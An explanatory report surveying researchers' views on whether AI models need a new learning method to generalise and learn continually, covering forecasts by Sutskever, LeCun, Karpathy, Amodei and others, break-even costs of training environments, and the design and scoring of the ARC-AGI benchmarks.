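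John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, expects models to be held back by their weakest abilities and poor judgement. Because of these limits, a new model amazes people but begins to seem dumb after a month or so of use, and Schulman finds it hard to predict how many more times this cycle will repeat. A model that writes far more code than a person has not made researchers 100 times more productive. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, thinks the answer depends on how far the current recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

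## The case that a new way of learning is needed and may take a decade or more

Other researchers think current training methods fall far short of the best possible way of learning, and that more training of the same kind will not close the gap. They expect these methods to keep improving and to earn a lot of money, but they think a system that learns as well as a person will need a method nobody has yet demonstrated. Several of them have guessed that this will take about a decade.

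Ilya Sutskever made the best-known version of this case in a November 2025 podcast interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a small research company with no products. He said that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", which he considers their most fundamental problem.

### Sutskever's two students

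Sutskever started from the puzzle that models were doing very well on hard tests, yet their economic impact seemed far behind. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might fix it but introduce a second one. When the programmer complained about the second bug, the model would bring back the first, and the two could alternate indefinitely.

He suggested that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused. He also blamed the way companies choose training tasks. Companies pretrain on all the text they can get, so they have little to choose, but for reinforcement learning they have to decide which tasks to build. Because they want good scores on launch day, they take ideas from the public tests. If models also generalise poorly, their scores will rise much faster than their usefulness.

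Sutskever then compared two students of competitive programming, in which people solve short coding problems against the clock. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and memorises the techniques. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Models are a more extreme version of the first student, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find, plus generated variations.

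As with Chollet's chess programs, a high score that took a great deal of practice is poor evidence of general ability. But the comparison between the two students doesn't show that practice does harm. A model with the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice in every occupation might do well in all of them, though at great expense. The comparison also doesn't explain what the second student has. When Patel asked, Sutskever said only that such people have "it", and that he had known one when he was an undergraduate.

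### Whether evolution explains the difference

One objection is that a child's fast learning may depend on knowledge present at birth, since evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain.

Sutskever accepts that evolution may well have supplied people's abilities in vision, hearing and movement. He credits Yann LeCun with the point that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but the teenager already sees extremely well. Sutskever remembers being excited about cars at five, and thinks he could already recognise them well enough to drive, even though a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety.

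Sutskever does not think evolution can explain how quickly and reliably people learn mathematics and programming, because both are too recent for it to have prepared anyone for them. Models know more mathematics than the average person, but he thinks the average person is much better at *learning* it. He concludes that people may "have just better machine learning, period".

Evolution did not prepare us for programming, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that people have a better learning principle. Evolution could have provided abilities that are more general than vision but still count as built-in knowledge, such as a sense of objects and causes, a capacity for language, or a talent for learning from teachers. Programming draws on all of these. People also designed programming languages and mathematical notation to suit human minds, so it is not surprising that people learn them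 easily. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has made the related point that a zebra can run within minutes of birth, which it can't have learned from experience.

If the advantage is mostly general built-in knowledge, developers might supply it through pretraining and would have less need for a new principle. Sutskever answers that pretraining already uses an enormous amount of data. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much and knows much less, but seems to understand what they know more deeply. This is an impression rather than a measurement, though many people who use the models share it.

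A new way of learning might include a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps towards an answer and receive one grade at the end, which is applied to every step. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a learner driver can immediately sense that they are driving badly without a teacher saying so. Sutskever thinks emotions may serve as a value function in people. He recalls reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

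Sutskever said that anything a model can do with a value function it can do without one, only more slowly. So a value function would make training more efficient, but it is not the missing principle. He has opinions about what that principle is but declined to give them, because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely. Outsiders can therefore assess only his reasons for thinking that something is missing. He takes the existence of people as proof that a solution is possible, though he allows that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make the problem harder.

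### Scaling and the estimate of 5 to 20 years

In Sutskever's account, AI researchers tried many ideas from 2012 to 2020, then mostly made one recipe bigger from about 2020 to 2025, which appealed to companies because the results were predictable. He agrees that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but does not believe it would transform everything. He concludes that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

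Since then, OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This doesn't contradict Sutskever's claim, which was about learning. Mathematics has checkable answers, so it is the sort of field in which his first student would excel. But anyone who took him to mean that models would soon stop making impressive progress has been wrong so far.

When Patel asked for a forecast, Sutskever answered "like 5 to 20" years, which from November 2025 means between late 2030 and late 2045. The question was about a system that can learn as well as a human and that becomes superhuman as a result. Three details affect how to use the estimate:

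- It includes the time the system needs to become superhuman, so human-level learning could come somewhat earlier.
- It does not require a system that can already do every job. Sutskever imagines something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and goes out to learn programming or medicine. In the terms of this report, he was forecasting human-level sample efficiency together with continual learning.
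- He gave no probability that the true date falls within the range.

He also expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out" while AI companies kept earning enormous revenues, so high revenues are not evidence against his forecast.

SSI has since become more confident, at least in public. In July 2026 it announced an investment from the chip-maker NVIDIA and access to hardware that would increase its computing power by an order of magnitude. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the press release (NVIDIA, 2026). This is consistent with his comment in the interview that showing a new idea works takes only moderate computing power, but building the best possible system takes much more.

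A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported a rumour that SSI's first model would update its own weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) while reading a document. One of the company's investors had said a launch was days away. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) reports that no model had appeared by 25 November. It forecasts a 3% chance that SSI will publish anything in 2026 and a 40% chance that it will have published nothing by the end of 2028. NVIDIA says it saw some of the secret research before investing, which is mild evidence that the work is promising, but NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to invest in a company that will buy its chips.

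### A world too big for a fixed model

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects instead that current models stop learning when training ends. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They explained their reasons in October 2026 in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview on the podcast of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Every agent therefore has to rely on approximations and keep updating them.

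A toy example shows why a small learner benefits from updating. Suppose a quantity alternates between 0 and 10, switching every 100 days, and a model can store only one number as its prediction. A fixed model has an average error of at least 5. A model that predicts yesterday's value is wrong only on the day of each switch, so its average error is 0.1. If the fixed model could also store a calendar of the switches, it would need no further learning. The hypothesis is that the real world always contains more than the model can store, however large the model becomes.

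The hypothesis seems right about much ordinary work, since no training set contains what a particular customer decided last Tuesday. But a model with fixed weights can look that up in a file of notes, so the hypothesis alone does not show that the weights have to change. Whether they do depends on how much a system can learn from the text it is given.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, believes that language models get most of their ability from imitating text, and he argues that a model can't learn by imitation how to be a continual learner. For example, a program might teach itself an unfamiliar game over millions of rounds, changing its weights as it goes. A language model could be trained on records of many such programs. But to predict how this one will play after its millionth round, the model would have to work out what the program had learned by then, and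 Byrnes thinks the only practical way to do that is to run the program. The program would then be doing the learning, and the language model would add nothing. Byrnes extends the argument to models trained with verifiable rewards.

Byrnes also believes that a model can use a set of complex, connected ideas fluently only if nearly all of them are already in its weights. If someone filled the prompt with a whole new field of science, the model would fail badly. In his view, language models sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of a century therefore couldn't invent new sciences just by writing longer and longer notes to one another.

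The Navier–Stokes result is some evidence against this view. Unless OpenAI was also updating the agents' weights during the run, any new ideas in the proof must have passed between the agents as text. Perhaps the proof needed only new combinations of familiar ideas, as Ord's remarks about automated proof suggest. Byrnes has answered a similar objection about an earlier mathematical system by pointing out that it relied on software to check its proofs, while people made progress in mathematics for centuries without such software.

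Byrnes's argument leaves one route open, in which developers have a model generate useful ideas and then train it on them. This would be real continual learning because the weights would change. He doubts that language models could keep this going without outside help, but he regards that as a separate question, which experiments can settle.

The traditional difficulty with changing the weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton says this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a method from his research group. It works like ordinary training but regularly resets a few of the network's least-used units, so the network always has fresh capacity. The group tested it on a long series of tasks that each involved telling two kinds of picture apart. A normally trained network was 89%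 accurate on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a much simpler linear model. Continual backprop largely prevented this decline.

Those experiments concern a network's ability to keep learning new things, which is a separate problem from forgetting. They also used small image classifiers, which are far from the trillion-parameter system that Oak Lab wants to run on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton says language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence, and he calls synthetic data "a big mistake". But if he is right that the ideas for curing forgetting already exist, continual learning might arrive quite soon. Neither the big world hypothesis nor Byrnes's argument implies any particular date.

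### World models and the decade of agents

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the main thing missing is a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. He wants it to predict only the features that matter, just as a driver can foresee that the car in front will brake without foreseeing how every leaf on the roadside trees will move. A system with such a model can compare the predicted results of different actions and choose the actions that bring it closest to its goal. This should help with generalisation, because the system could use the same predictions for goals it wasn't trained on.

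LeCun and colleagues at Meta tested a version of this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the recordings, picking up objects and putting them down where the researchers wanted. Sixty-two hours is very little robot data, but a million hours of video is about 114 years of non-stop viewing, so the result looks far less human-like when all the training is counted. The world model can also make bad predictions in situations unlike its training data, which would make its plans bad too.

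In October 2024 LeCun said that getting all the parts of his design to work would take years, if not a decade. A few months later he predicted that something better would replace the current kind of language model in three to five years. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models.

Karpathy's estimate is also about a decade, but he reached it differently. In October 2025 he told Patel that people should speak of the decade of agents instead of the year of agents. He had in mind an agent that could work something like an employee or an intern. The agents of the time were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer properly and did not remember what people told them. Karpathy thought these problems were solvable but difficult, and after some 15 years in the field, about ten years felt right to him.

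His estimate is based partly on his experience with self-driving cars at Tesla, where he led the AI team. A car could give a nearly perfect demonstration ride more than ten years ago, and companies have been working on the remaining failures ever since. He says each additional "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. In an estimate of this kind, the decade is the total time needed for many hard pieces of engineering and does not depend on a single discovery.

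Some of those pieces have progressed faster than he expected. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents heavily, which suggests that the agents work. But they work best where a program can check the result, and AI has not yet replaced Patel's video editor. Karpathy's complaint about memory has held up better than his complaint about intelligence.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In late November 2026 Patel brought together two forecasters who disagree about how soon these limits will matter. Ege Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Daniel Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Patel expected a debate, but they agreed on more than he had thought.

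Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50% and Erdil at about 20%, though Erdil's own wording was 10–20% over the next three years. Erdil traces the difference to the idea of a software-only singularity, in which AI finds ever more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed supply of computers and real-world data. The gains would have to continue through many orders of magnitude before running out, and Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that they would.

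Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, but that it may take until 2028 or 2029. He does not deny that current models learn inefficiently, but he expects this weakness, along with many others, to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research. So he could accept nearly everything Sutskever says about today's models and still expect a solution within about two years. Whether he is right depends on whether AI can find new learning methods and not only improve existing ones.

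Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In a 2025 interview with Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, Patel described Erdil as expecting another 30 years before AI could do literally all remote work, and Besiroglu's estimate was only about five years shorter. Full automation is presumably at least as demanding as automating remote work, so Erdil's median has become about 15 years earlier in less than two years. In a 2025 discussion published by Epoch AI, he had already said that some of his predictions from November 2023 were too conservative, especially about mathematics. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that many forecasters had made the same mistake.

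Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will become able to beat any video game on Steam and to control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Anyone will be able to check both predictions within about a year, whereas a forecast with a median of 2040 will take much longer to check. The game result will be most informative if we know how much practice the AI needed before it won. Folding laundry in a stranger's bedroom would be a much better test of the robot than folding it on the table where it trained, which involves hardly any distribution shift.

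If both predictions come true in the easier sense, they will fit Erdil's view that AI can become very capable without an explosion. If AI fails at ordinary commercial games even with unlimited practice, Kokotajlo's expectation of superintelligence in 2027 will almost certainly have been wrong too.

### Does needing a breakthrough make it distant?

If a new idea is missing, it isn't necessarily a long way off, though many readers assume so. New ideas come at unpredictable times.

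Suppose that one idea is missing and that researchers have the same chance of finding it every year. If the average wait is m years, the probability that they find it within t years is

1 − e^(−t/m).

If the average wait for a breakthrough is 10 years, the median is 6.9 years, with a 10% chance of success in just over a year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 23. Another forecaster might think ordinary engineering will be enough and expect it to take 7 years, with an 80% chance that it takes between 5 and 9. The two medians are nearly the same, but the first forecaster should give a 26% chance of a solution within three years and the second, assuming a bell curve, less than 1%. The need for a breakthrough makes the forecast much wider, and in this case it also makes an early solution more likely.

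Erdil's numbers fit this pattern. If the chance per year is constant and the total chance reaches 50% by 2040, the chance over the next three years is about 14%, in the middle of the range he gave for an explosion. The two figures are for different events, so the match may be a coincidence. Even so, a median 14 years away can coexist with a substantial risk of something extreme very soon.

Needing a breakthrough causes some delay, because developers have to turn the idea into a large working system. Three years passed between the transformer paper and GPT-3. Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years can be split into a search for the idea and the time needed to build the system. If he meant a 10% chance of less than 5 years and a 10% chance of more than 20, his range fits a search lasting seven years on average plus a fixed delay of about four years, with a median near the end of 2034. On this reading,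 only the four years are strictly a delay, and the rest is uncertainty about when someone will have the idea.

The forecast depends heavily on how many ideas are missing. If each takes 10 years to find on average, researchers have a 63% chance of finding a single missing idea within a decade. If there are two and they can start looking for the second only after finding the first, the chance of finding both in that time is 26%. If they can look for both at once, it is 40%. Sutskever talks as if there were one central principle. LeCun's design has several parts that all have to work, and Karpathy lists several separate problems, so a wait of a decade is easier to justify on their views than on Sutskever's.

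A long search without success is also evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose a forecaster thinks a problem is equally likely to be easy, with an average wait of 5 years, or hard, with an average wait of 50. The chance of success in the next three years is then about 25%. After ten years without success, the easy version looks much less likely, and the chance for the following three years drops to about 11%. For decades, researchers have wanted networks that learn from fewer examples, which favours the hard version.

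Sutskever has a partial reply. He told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", leaving more companies than ideas. If few people were looking for new ideas between 2020 and 2025, those years are weak evidence of how hard the problem is. He also thinks a shortage of computers is unlikely to slow the search. AlexNet, the 2012 network that revived the field, ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he equates to about two of today's. A small group could therefore find the idea at almost any time. Once someone releases a system that uses it, competitors will know that it exists, although Sutskever doubts they will immediately see how it works.

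The rate could also change. If AI doubled the rate at which researchers find new learning ideas, the chance of success within three years in the first example would rise from 26% to 45%. METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled, but this doesn't show that researchers are finding new learning ideas twice as fast, because METR measured well-specified tasks and people still supplied most of the major ideas.

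Some people in the industry doubt that continual learning needs a breakthrough. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it looks, according to *Teaching AI to learn* in the online publication Transformer. Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, Patel still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities. Douglas did not define "satisfying", so he could reasonably claim partial success if models get better at keeping and using notes. On the stricter reading, which requires changes to the model itself, his prediction looks very likely to fail.

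## The case that broad training makes a single solution unnecessary

Some people who build language models think the generalisation problem may shrink from year to year without a breakthrough, so there may never be a date on which anyone solves it. If companies train models on enough kinds of task, few tasks will be unfamiliar, and the models will handle those with general skills learned from the rest.

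In June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel said AI companies' big research bet is that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will more or less produce AGI. The companies hope the models will learn, for example, how to keep making progress on an open-ended project for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Lambert made a similar bet about continual learning. According to Transformer, he wrote that if companies just keep scaling they will get "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

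### Building the tasks

An environment consists of the actions a model can take and the setting in which it takes them. A task adds an instruction and a grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, give a copy of Airbnb's website as an example. The model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and a program checks the answer. The model learns nothing from a task if all of its attempts fail or all of them succeed, so builders want tasks that it solves at least 2–3% of the time.

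Companies first trained models on mathematics and code, then on office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in the year from September 2025.

Few companies publish how many tasks they use to train agents, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists about 85,000. An AI agent built 1,827 of the task environments by itself. One task, which is hard to solve but easy to check, is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, under spending limits that depend on the price of the hotel.

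The variety of training environments seems to matter more than the number of tasks. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that when a model trains in only a few environments, adding more tasks hardly helps. There is a lot of variety left to cover. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that public tests of AI agents cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks in a standard list of American jobs, or about 5%. Mercor sells training data, so it benefits from pointing out gaps, and AI companies' private training environments may cover much more. Still, broad training will take a very long time to succeed unless practice on some tasks helps with others.

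### Amodei on continual learning

Amodei thinks broad training will help, as he explained in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. His main evidence is the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a fairly small collection of literary text, and improvements on that kind of text did not carry over well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, effectively performing a crude linear regression. Amodei believes reinforcement learning is going through the same change, as companies move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

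Patel repeated his objection that companies are still building in particular skills, such as using Slack. Amodei replied that Anthropic does not aim to teach every skill this way, just as nobody pretrains a model on every possible sentence.

Amodei admits the gap in sample efficiency is a real puzzle, but he guesses it doesn't matter. He places pretraining between evolution and a person's lifetime of learning, because evolution gives people a head start that models lack. If that is right, counting pretraining against a model is a bit like counting evolution against a child. He compares in-context learning to learning on the job, though he says it is a little weaker and more short-term. A context of a million tokens holds what a person might need days or weeks to read.

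He said that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough", without continual learning, to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do digital work through the same interfaces as people. He expected these two methods to get most of the way there. He also saw a good chance that AI companies would solve continual learning within a year or two (by February 2028). He thought this probably wouldn't need a breakthrough, because one approach is to make contexts longer, which he considered an engineering problem.

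Amodei gave at least a 90% chance that the country of geniuses would arrive within ten years. He had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three years. He expected that it could do the job of a video editor who had worked with Patel for six months. His main technical doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He said Anthropic already saw substantial generalisation from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, but gave no measurements.

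Coding is his best example. Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year, because it can read the code and pick up what a new employee would take months to learn. Patel replied that programming is unusual because a codebase is a written record of the work, while much of what his video editors know about his taste isn't written down.

### What it costs to teach a skill

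The comparison with GPT-2 also leaves out the cost of building each environment, whereas GPT-2's training text was already on the web. Patel's June essay gives the optimists' answer, which is that models may be only a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training, but a company pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

As an illustration, suppose it costs $10 million to teach a model a skill and customers use the skill 100 million times. The training then costs 10 cents a use. The $10 million is invented, but actual prices can lead to a similar figure. Barber and Denain report prices of $200 to $2,000 per task and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate that each task also uses about $2,400 of computing over five training runs. At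 those prices, ten copies of complex products and 2,000 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $9.8 million, including the computing. (The three founded a company that sells such tasks, and their article argues that AI companies should spend more on each one.)

Let C be the cost of training, h the cost of having a person do the task once, and m the cost of running the model once. Training pays for itself when the number of uses is greater than

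C / (h − m).

If C is $10 million, h is $20 and m is $1, the model has to do the task about 526,000 times to break even. Companies around the world process far more invoices than that. But if one firm has its own unusual procedure for approving refunds and uses it 1,000 times, the training costs $10,000 per use. If a delivery company needs 20 new routes for one day because a bridge is closed, the training costs $500,000 per route and takes longer than the closure lasts.

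Better sample efficiency would change these results. If training needed a thousandth of the data and cost a thousandth as much, the firm would break even after about 526 refunds. So the cost argument explains why poor sample efficiency is tolerable for common tasks, but rare tasks still depend on improving it. Companies must also pay for computing each time they train a new model, even if they already have the training material. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that developers buy website copies once and reuse them for later models.

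A supporter of broad training would say that nobody needs to train a model on the closed bridge. The model would already be good at planning routes and could read about the bridge in its prompt. This works if the relevant information exists in writing and fits in the context.

Mowshowitz thinks such workarounds can help a lot. Patel had complained that a model learns his writing style during a session and then loses it. In the 2025 newsletter *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz suggested that Patel save a set of good examples and supply them every time. In the same exchange, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but Greenblatt sees these as differences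 of degree that are already shrinking.

Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* also describes a gradual change, in which a company adds a round of training on workplace data every week and later every day. If continual learning arrives gradually, people may never agree on when it was solved. At the time of the exchange, Patel gave a 50% chance that AI would learn details and preferences on the job as well as a person by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave the same chance by the end of 2028.

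### Reed's opposite conclusion

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) agrees that models become good at what they practise, but concludes that they will not become generally competent until they have been slowly deployed throughout the economy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects that AI researchers confined to a data centre would keep raising their test scores and appear to approach superintelligence, but that these gains would not carry over to the outside world.

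Reed argues that programmers left their actual work on the internet, but for most jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. He compares learning from this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He says Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

He doesn't think simulation solves this, because a system that hasn't yet learned a job can't check whether its simulation is right. Even in programming, he notes, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Some information doesn't exist until customers, voters or opponents react. Reed has spent weeks planning his strategy for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, only to see the plan fail almost as soon as play begins.

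Reed therefore expects AI companies to take over industries one at a time. Hospitals, manufacturers and armies that hold records of real work would then have more bargaining power than they realise. He also complains that whenever Patel challenged Amodei about generalisation, Amodei fell back on the GPT-2 comparison. That describes the interview fairly, but AI companies may have evidence they don't publish.

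Reed is less convincing on sample efficiency. He argues that even a huge improvement is useless if there are no data to learn from. But a new employee also starts with no data about the firm and is often useful within months. An AI that learned as quickly would still need to be deployed, but a few months might be enough, and one copy could pass on what it learned to the others. Reed's argument therefore implies slow deployment only if learning stays inefficient. He replies that researchers couldn't develop such a learner in a data centre, because they would have no realistic range of problems to test it on. Forethought proposes developing a learning method on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones. This partly answers Reed, since companies already have thousands of environments, but nobody knows whether those are varied enough.

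### Patel on learning from the job

Patel's June essay takes a position between Amodei's and Reed's. Patel argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a company can run thousands of attempts from exactly the same starting point. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop, yet models have learned to use computers much more slowly than they have learned to program. One reason is that Amazon won't let a thousand agents practise on its checkout page. Patel expects AI to become able to build good copies of websites, which would help. But nobody can replay an election or a court case a thousand times, and the result may take months or years to arrive.

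Patel concludes that the most valuable data appear only when people use the model. In a workplace, the model can learn how the parts of the organisation work together and which of its own mistakes tend to recur there. AI companies use about 30–50% of their computing power to serve users, but almost none of the experience gained in doing so improves the model.

Patel thinks these lessons have to reach the weights because keeping everything in the context takes too much memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, so a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes. Its weights hold only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, about 35 million times less than a token in the context takes up. Newer designs store contexts more compactly, but Patel also believes that compression helps a learner understand, because the learner has to keep the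 general lesson and drop the details.

Changing the weights brings back the problem of sample efficiency. The code editor Cursor has an autocomplete model that learns from use, but it learns only which edits people accept, and it has over 400 million requests a day to learn from. One user's work provides far less data.

Patel suggests two ways round this. In on-policy self-distillation, the model learns to make the same predictions as a copy of itself that has the whole session in its context. This needs no grader and gives feedback on every token, but it can transfer only what the copy learned in context. In the more speculative method, which he calls dreaming, the model builds a simulation of the job and practises in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, would probably beat a human novice after both had two hours on a new Atari game, because it plays dozens of imagined moves for every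 real one. However, a workplace is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and Reed's doubts about simulation apply too.

Patel imagined that by the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside someone for a week and get a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the base model would absorb what the AI had learned. The model would improve at tasks close to those it already knew, and then at tasks close to the new ones. Most progress would come from use after release. This requires at least one technique that no company has yet shown working at scale for many different jobs, so Patel's version depends more on a breakthrough than Amodei's does. By November Patel was putting more weight on AI-run research to find such techniques.

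### Which abilities would come first

These views predict different orders of progress. Suppose no AI company has trained a model to schedule a hospital's operating theatres and no hospital uses AI to schedule them.

If Amodei is right, models will get better at scheduling operating theatres with each release, because they are training on a wider range of other work. They will learn tasks that are hard to check later than programming, but without a separate training effort for each. If broad training only improves models at the tasks they practise, the order in which they learn tasks will depend on cost. Common office tasks will come first, theatre scheduling will improve when somebody pays for a simulated hospital to train in, and training on one firm's refund procedure may never be worth the money.

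Reed's argument implies that models will stay poor at the job until an AI company wins hospital customers and gains access to their records. The models will then improve at hospital work but not much elsewhere, and a rival with better AI researchers but no hospital customers will fall behind in that field. On Patel's June account, models will start out competent enough to be useful and improve while hospitals use them, even between major releases. They will next improve at related work such as planning beds.

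The order in which models have improved so far does little to distinguish these views, because all of them predict that mathematics and programming would come first. A better test would be to score each new model on several kinds of work that are common but poorly recorded and hard to replay, such as negotiating with suppliers. If models improved at this work before any training or deployment in those fields, that would favour Amodei's view. Someone inside an AI company would probably have to run the test, because outsiders can't see which training environments the company has bought.

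## Do tests on unfamiliar tasks show that models generalise?

Outsiders cannot see what AI companies train their models on, but they can write new tasks and keep them secret. The best-known tests of this kind are the three ARC-AGI benchmarks from ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop. All three use coloured-grid puzzles that should need no specialist knowledge. AI systems took about five years to do well on the first, a little over a year on the second and just over five months on the third.

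### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet published the ARC-AGI-1 test in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each task shows a few pairs of grids. The player must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as colouring in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models bigger hardly raised their scores. The first large gains from language models came in late 2024 with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

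ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, also uses grids but needs more steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 a task. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on the results of 4 December. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware. Commercial models do slightly better, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

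ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games that come with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (25 March 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo key and a click. Nothing happens until the player moves, so quick reactions don't help. The player has to experiment to learn what the moves do, guess the aim and plan how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine the rules from earlier levels.

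The designers tried hard to make the games unfamiliar. They banned letters, numbers and cultural signs such as green for "go". A game may use only very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The designers also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Only 25 games are public. The 110 private ones are harder and deliberately use different mechanics, so someone who had studied every public game would still meet new rules. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and keeps the other 55 for its competition.

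ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people played each game once, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. It therefore describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, but a typical person would not score 100%. On the public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, according to the counts in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten players finished one game, while 2 of 14 finished another.

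### Scoring by the number of moves

The score measures action efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the AI takes a moves, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

ARC Prize sets h to the median number of moves used by people who completed the level. If there are two middle values, it uses the higher one.

If the baseline is 30 moves, a model that takes 40 moves scores (30/40)², or 56%, and one that takes 60 scores 25%. A model that takes 24 would score 156%, but the cap reduces this to 115%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline (here 150 moves), by which point it could score at most 4% on the level.

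Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. A model that matches the baseline on the first five levels but never finishes the last one scores 15/21, or 71%. The total score is the average over all games. Each game's score is capped at 100%, so great speed in one game can't make up for failure in another.

ARC Prize changed the rules on 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*. Before then, the baseline was the second-best player instead of the median one, and the cap was 100%. In at least one level, an early choice that the player had to make blind could rule out the shortest solution, so a comparison with the second-best player partly measured luck. The foundation says the new rules raise scores by only about half a percentage point. (The formula in the revised paper applies the cap before squaring, which would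 allow a level score of 132%. ARC Prize gives 115% as the maximum in the paper's text and in its documentation.)

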